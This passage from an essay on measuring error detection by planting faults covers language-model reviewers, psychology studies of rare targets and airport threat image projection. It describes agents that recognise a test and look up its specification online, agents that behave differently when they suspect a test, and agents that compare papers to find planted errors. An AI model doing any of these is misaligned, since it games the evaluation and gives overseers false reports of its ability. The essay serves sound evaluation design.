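The fresh session did significantly better than a repeated review in the original one. The first version of the paper also reported a clear advantage over a single review in the original session, but the revision no longer does. Song excluded one run after finding that most of the text in its results also appeared in the script that created the files. In the first version, Song had also tested only the first of three runs, which happened to be the best for the fresh session.

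This fits Tsui's result for natural errors. A fresh session may make the model more likely to criticise earlier work, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

### Checks that compute

A program that calculates the right answer doesn't depend on what the model finds plausible. To detect the wrong divisor, the laboratory could simulate thousands of sets of five readings with a known variance. The faulty code would return, on average, only 80 percent of that variance, even if every available model considered the code correct. The check must be independent of the agent's mistake, because an agent that thinks the wrong divisor is correct might write a test that expects it.

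Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Blind Spots*, built a checker from the errors that language models had missed in programs written in COBOL, an old language that many companies still use. Experts studied the models' reviews of 100 programs and sorted the missed errors into types. The team then wrote rules that search a program's text for more than 30 kinds of error and added any warnings to the model's instructions.

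On 100 new programs, four models found between 45 and 63 percent of the known errors by themselves, and between 48 and 74 percent with the rules' warnings. Most of the improvement came from errors that the rules had already found, so it mainly shows that the models accepted the warnings. The known errors included only those that the model or the rules had detected, so all these rates are too high if both missed some.

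With the warnings, however, models mentioned only about 45 to 70 percent of the problems they had found without them. Fandina and colleagues suggest that the warnings drew attention away from everything else. A laboratory could avoid this by running the rules and the model separately, then combining their findings.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the right answer. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller or larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check cannot distinguish them from two models that are right. In models' written answers, the check detected 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

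### Are shared blind spots shrinking?

There is good evidence that models have become better at correcting themselves. Tsui's blind spot nearly disappeared in reasoning models, and GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 wrong programs. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes corrections that follow an obvious contradiction from those in which a model questions a step that has not yet caused any trouble. Reasoning models consistently made the second kind, which is needed to catch silent errors in an analysis, while ordinary models rarely did.

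However, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. The legal and accounting examples also come from the second half of 2026. Lu and colleagues also found that the strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from reviewing their own answers. They suggest that these models had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 73 to 96 percent of answers from two families of reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2 percent of answers from two older families.

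An agent's detection rate for its own errors can fall even when its final analyses are just as good. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 100 analyses and can recognise 8 of them. An older version leaves all 10 for the review, where a fresh session of the same model catches 8. A newer version corrects those 8 while it works, so only 2 reach the review, and the fresh session catches neither. The detection rate falls from 80 percent to zero, but 2 errors remain in the final analyses in both cases.

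Similarly, a second model can catch a smaller share of the first model's errors even as both models improve. If two models each err 20 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in 8.8 percent of cases. If their error rates fall to 5 percent and the correlation rises to 0.5, both are wrong in only 2.6 percent of cases. But the second model is now wrong in 53 percent of the cases where the first is wrong, up from 44 percent.

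## Does it matter whether the one being tested expects the test?

The earlier table of 1,000 balance reports assumed that a reviewer objects at the same rates whether errors are common or rare. But people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A tester who plants many errors may therefore measure a higher detection rate than the same reviewers would reach in ordinary work.

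### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for a target in displays somewhat like airport X-ray images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) ran a similar experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, with twenty people looking for a tool among pictures of toys, birds, clothes, fruits and vegetables. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

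| Displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

The people who couldn't correct themselves missed more tools as tools became rarer, but they also raised fewer false alarms. They may have become less willing to say "yes" without getting worse at telling the displays apart. Psychologists measure the ability to tell them apart as

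d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With the averages in the table, d′ is about 3.7 in all three rows, so only the willingness changed.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a very large effect on willingness and no significant effect on ability. The shifts in willingness were largest in small studies, a possible sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right, which seldom happens in real searches.

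Some of this reluctance is reasonable. Suppose a reviewer gives each report a suspicion score. Clean reports average 0 and faulty ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 2. If a share p of the reports is faulty, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by objecting to every score above

1 + ln((1 − p)/p)/2.

| Faulty reports | Objects to scores above | Faulty reports detected | Clean reports rejected |
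|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

This reviewer would score 84 percent on a test in which half the reports are faulty, but would catch 10 percent of errors in ordinary work. The drop would be smaller for someone who considers a missed error much worse than a false alarm. A tester could measure the drop by planting errors at a realistic rate, but at a rate of 1 percent, planting 20 errors would take 2,000 reports.

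The effect may also be weaker in slow, careful work. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered in under three seconds. Those who could correct themselves caught many of their own misses, so they had often noticed the tool just after answering. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute misses to lapses of attention, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Neither explanation necessarily applies to a referee who spends two hours on a paper. Studies of radiologists, who take longer over each image, have had mixed results.

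### Fake threats in real luggage

Many airports add fake threats so that screeners see threats more often. In threat image projection, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the scan again with the fake image removed. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag. Artificial signals had earlier been used to keep radar operators alert. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales quote Broadbent's 1964 remark that people had often suggested using such signals for industrial inspectors too.

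Planted targets can improve detection of real ones, but perhaps only of the same kind. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students looked for a rare letter T among Ls. They found more of the ordinary Ts when the researchers added 50 extra ones to the task. When students had to look for both T and O, planting only one of the letters improved detection of that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted more often.

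How often each kind of target appears seems to affect detection outside the laboratory too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a smartphone game in which players searched luggage for 78 forbidden items. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A laboratory that regularly plants wrong constants might therefore get better at finding them but no better at noticing an unsuitable method.

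Projection also lets airports measure how screeners' attention fades, which they couldn't do with real bombs. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a checkpoint study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted threats after ten minutes. The detection rate first fell by 2 percent, then declined faster as the shift went on.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport to find out whether the screeners' scores were meaningful. If the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reasonably consistent score, with at least 70 percent of the variation between screeners reflecting real differences. At the airport's planting rate of 2.9 percent, a screener would see that many in about 3,400 bags.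 The scores also predicted results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited objects through the checkpoint. Earlier evidence was weaker, with one study finding a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

A score can rank screeners correctly and still overstate how many real threats they would catch. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic, for example because a gun lay in plain view on a small purse or an object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners at that airport detected 88 percent of planted threats on average, and Riz à Porta and colleagues think this is probably higher than the rate for real threats.

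Covert tests can give far worse results. According to Police Magazine (2007), screeners in Los Angeles missed bomb materials in 75 percent of 70 tests in 2006, and those at O'Hare in Chicago missed them in 60 percent of 75. These figures can't be compared directly with the 88 percent because they are old and come from another country. A covert test also covers the whole checkpoint, including threats that never appear on a bag's X-ray.

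Expectation probably explains little of the difference between projection scores and real detection, because projection runs continually. Screeners are just as aware that a fake might appear when they look at a real bomb as when they look at a planted image. A laboratory could likewise keep expectation the same during tests and ordinary work by planting faults continually at a low rate instead of announcing a test week.

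### What the instructions give away

A language model that reviews each report in a new session can't learn from experience that errors are rare, but its instructions can suggest how likely an error is. Abram contrasts telling a system that a paper contains an error with asking it to review the paper for correctness. The second task also requires the system to judge whether anything is wrong, which Abram considers more realistic and much harder.

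The hint helps the reviewer with the suspicion scores. If told that exactly one of ten reports is faulty, the reviewer can pick the one with the highest score and will be right 67 percent of the time. When judging reports one by one, with the same share faulty, the reviewer catches only 46 percent of the faulty ones.

Something similar happens with people. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which the prevalence effect disappeared when people had to pick the item most like the target instead of deciding whether the target was there. The effect came back in a later study that also asked people whether the item they chose was the target.

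Instructions also matter for AI reviewers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Claude Code found more than twice as many of the same machine-learning errors with detailed instructions, mostly because the instructions named the types of error to look for. Instructions can affect how readily a reviewer objects as well as how well it detects errors. When Dong clarified an auditor's task, the auditor became more reluctant to object, rejecting fewer correct programs but also catching fewer faulty ones. Its d′ calculated from Dong's figures rose from about 0.7 to 1.0, so it also became somewhat better at telling the two apart.

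All of these instructions asked for a check. An agent with an ordinary task has to notice the fault while doing something else. To compare the three situations, a tester could give an agent the balance readings, the reference weight and the wrong calibration constant, with one of these instructions:

| Instruction | What the agent has to work out | Failure when the constant is correct |
|---|---|---|
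| Find the error in this calibration file | Where the error is | Invents an error |
| Check this file, then weigh the block | Whether there is an error, and where | Raises a false alarm |
| Weigh the block | That the file needs checking at all | Changes a correct constant |

The gap between the first and last rows would show how much of a detection rate depends on the hint. The gap could be small for some faults, since a hint doesn't give an agent the skill to find them. In *HEP-Ex-Bench*, agents did no better on average with a detailed prompt that warned them about the detector's response.

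### When an agent recognises a test

An agent may work out that it is being tested even without a hint in the instructions. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents that recognised a web-search test during a long session and then looked online for its specification. Planted errors may also give a test away, as a floating gun does in an X-ray image, for instance if the altered sentence doesn't match the paper's style.

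Suppose an agent catches 90 percent of errors when it suspects a test and 60 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects half of the tests but only 5 percent of ordinary tasks, it will catch 75 percent of errors in the tests and 61.5 percent of similar errors in ordinary work. The test score would instead be too low if the agent checked less carefully when it suspected a test because it assumed that nothing in a test mattered.

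Testers can make an agent less likely to recognize a test by planting faults in copies of real tasks, with the usual file names and instructions. Abdelnabi and colleagues also recommend examining the agent's reasoning and its use of tools and files. This can reveal that the agent found the answer key, but an agent may suspect a test without writing that down.

### When the answers become public

A published set of planted errors gets easier with time. New models may train on the papers and the list of errors, and an agent with web access can look them up. Abram points out that a training cut-off date doesn't fully solve the problem, because information about a paper also spreads through forum posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks. If the errors were planted in published papers, an agent can also download the original, compare the two versions and find a flipped sign without understanding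 the equation.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that a model may improve on a test just by learning its format, even if it has never seen the questions. They also warn that tests can stay in use long after they are out of date. For example, datasets from the early 1990s for detecting computer intrusions were obsolete within two years but stayed in wide use for over a decade.

Airports face a mild version of this problem. In Buser and colleagues' study, each of the two image libraries showed about 250 objects from four angles. The average screener saw about 1,650 planted images in four years, which works out to seeing each object roughly three times. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

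A tester can estimate how much exposure to an old set of planted errors raises a model's score by running two models on that set and a fresh one. Suppose a model trained before the old set came out finds 60 percent of the errors in each, so the sets seem equally hard for it. If a newer model finds 90 percent in the old set and 75 percent in the fresh one, the extra 15 points probably come from exposure to the old set.

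A test stays useful for longer if its planted errors are secret, but outsiders then can't check whether they are really errors. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when a company runs the model, because the tester has to send the company every paper and trust it not to train on them. *HEP-Ex-Bench* avoids this by running the agent's finished pipeline offline on the benchmark's sealed datasets. This wouldn't work for an AI reviewer, which has to read the paper itself.

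Fresh errors don't have to be kept secret before the test, but someone has to make and verify a new batch each time. If checking one error takes 20 minutes, a set of 150 requires 50 hours of expert work. A language model can write the errors with less human work, although Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that it may share biases with the model under test. New batches also vary in difficulty. Abram notes that papers from different months may differ in topic and quality, and this could be mistaken for a change in the system. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping some tasks stable for comparison over time and adding new ones regularly.

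### The price of secrecy

A secret test takes up the time of people who think they are dealing with something real, and how much time depends mainly on when the tester reveals the fake. At the airport with a planting rate of 2.9 percent, the fakes lead to at most 29 second looks per 1,000 bags. LIGO scientists spent six months on the Big Dog because it was meant to test every step toward a discovery. A laboratory that only wants to know whether anyone notices a wrong constant can reveal the test as soon as someone reports the error in writing, before anyone reruns months of data.

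Late disclosure can also make people slower to act on real faults. If a laboratory plants 20 faults a year and its staff find all of them along with 5 real ones, four out of five faults they find are planted. Staff who know this may be tempted to wait to hear whether a fault was planted before they act on it.

The tester needs to record every planted fault, including the affected files, the original values and the removal date, and should give a copy of the record to someone outside the project. When researchers searched LIGO's old data again, an unrecorded test from 2007 looked like a merger of two neutron stars. Where possible, the tester should plant faults only in a separate copy of the data and code, as Zhou did.

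If a fault has to go into a shared file, the tester should restore the saved original afterwards instead of reversing the change. Suppose the tester raises the calibration constant from 0.50 to 0.51, and an agent notices and corrects it. A script that then removes the planted 2 percent will lower the correct constant to 0.49, creating a real error. Restoring the file doesn't repair results that other programs have already calculated from the faulty version, so the laboratory has to find and rerun those before it publishes anything.
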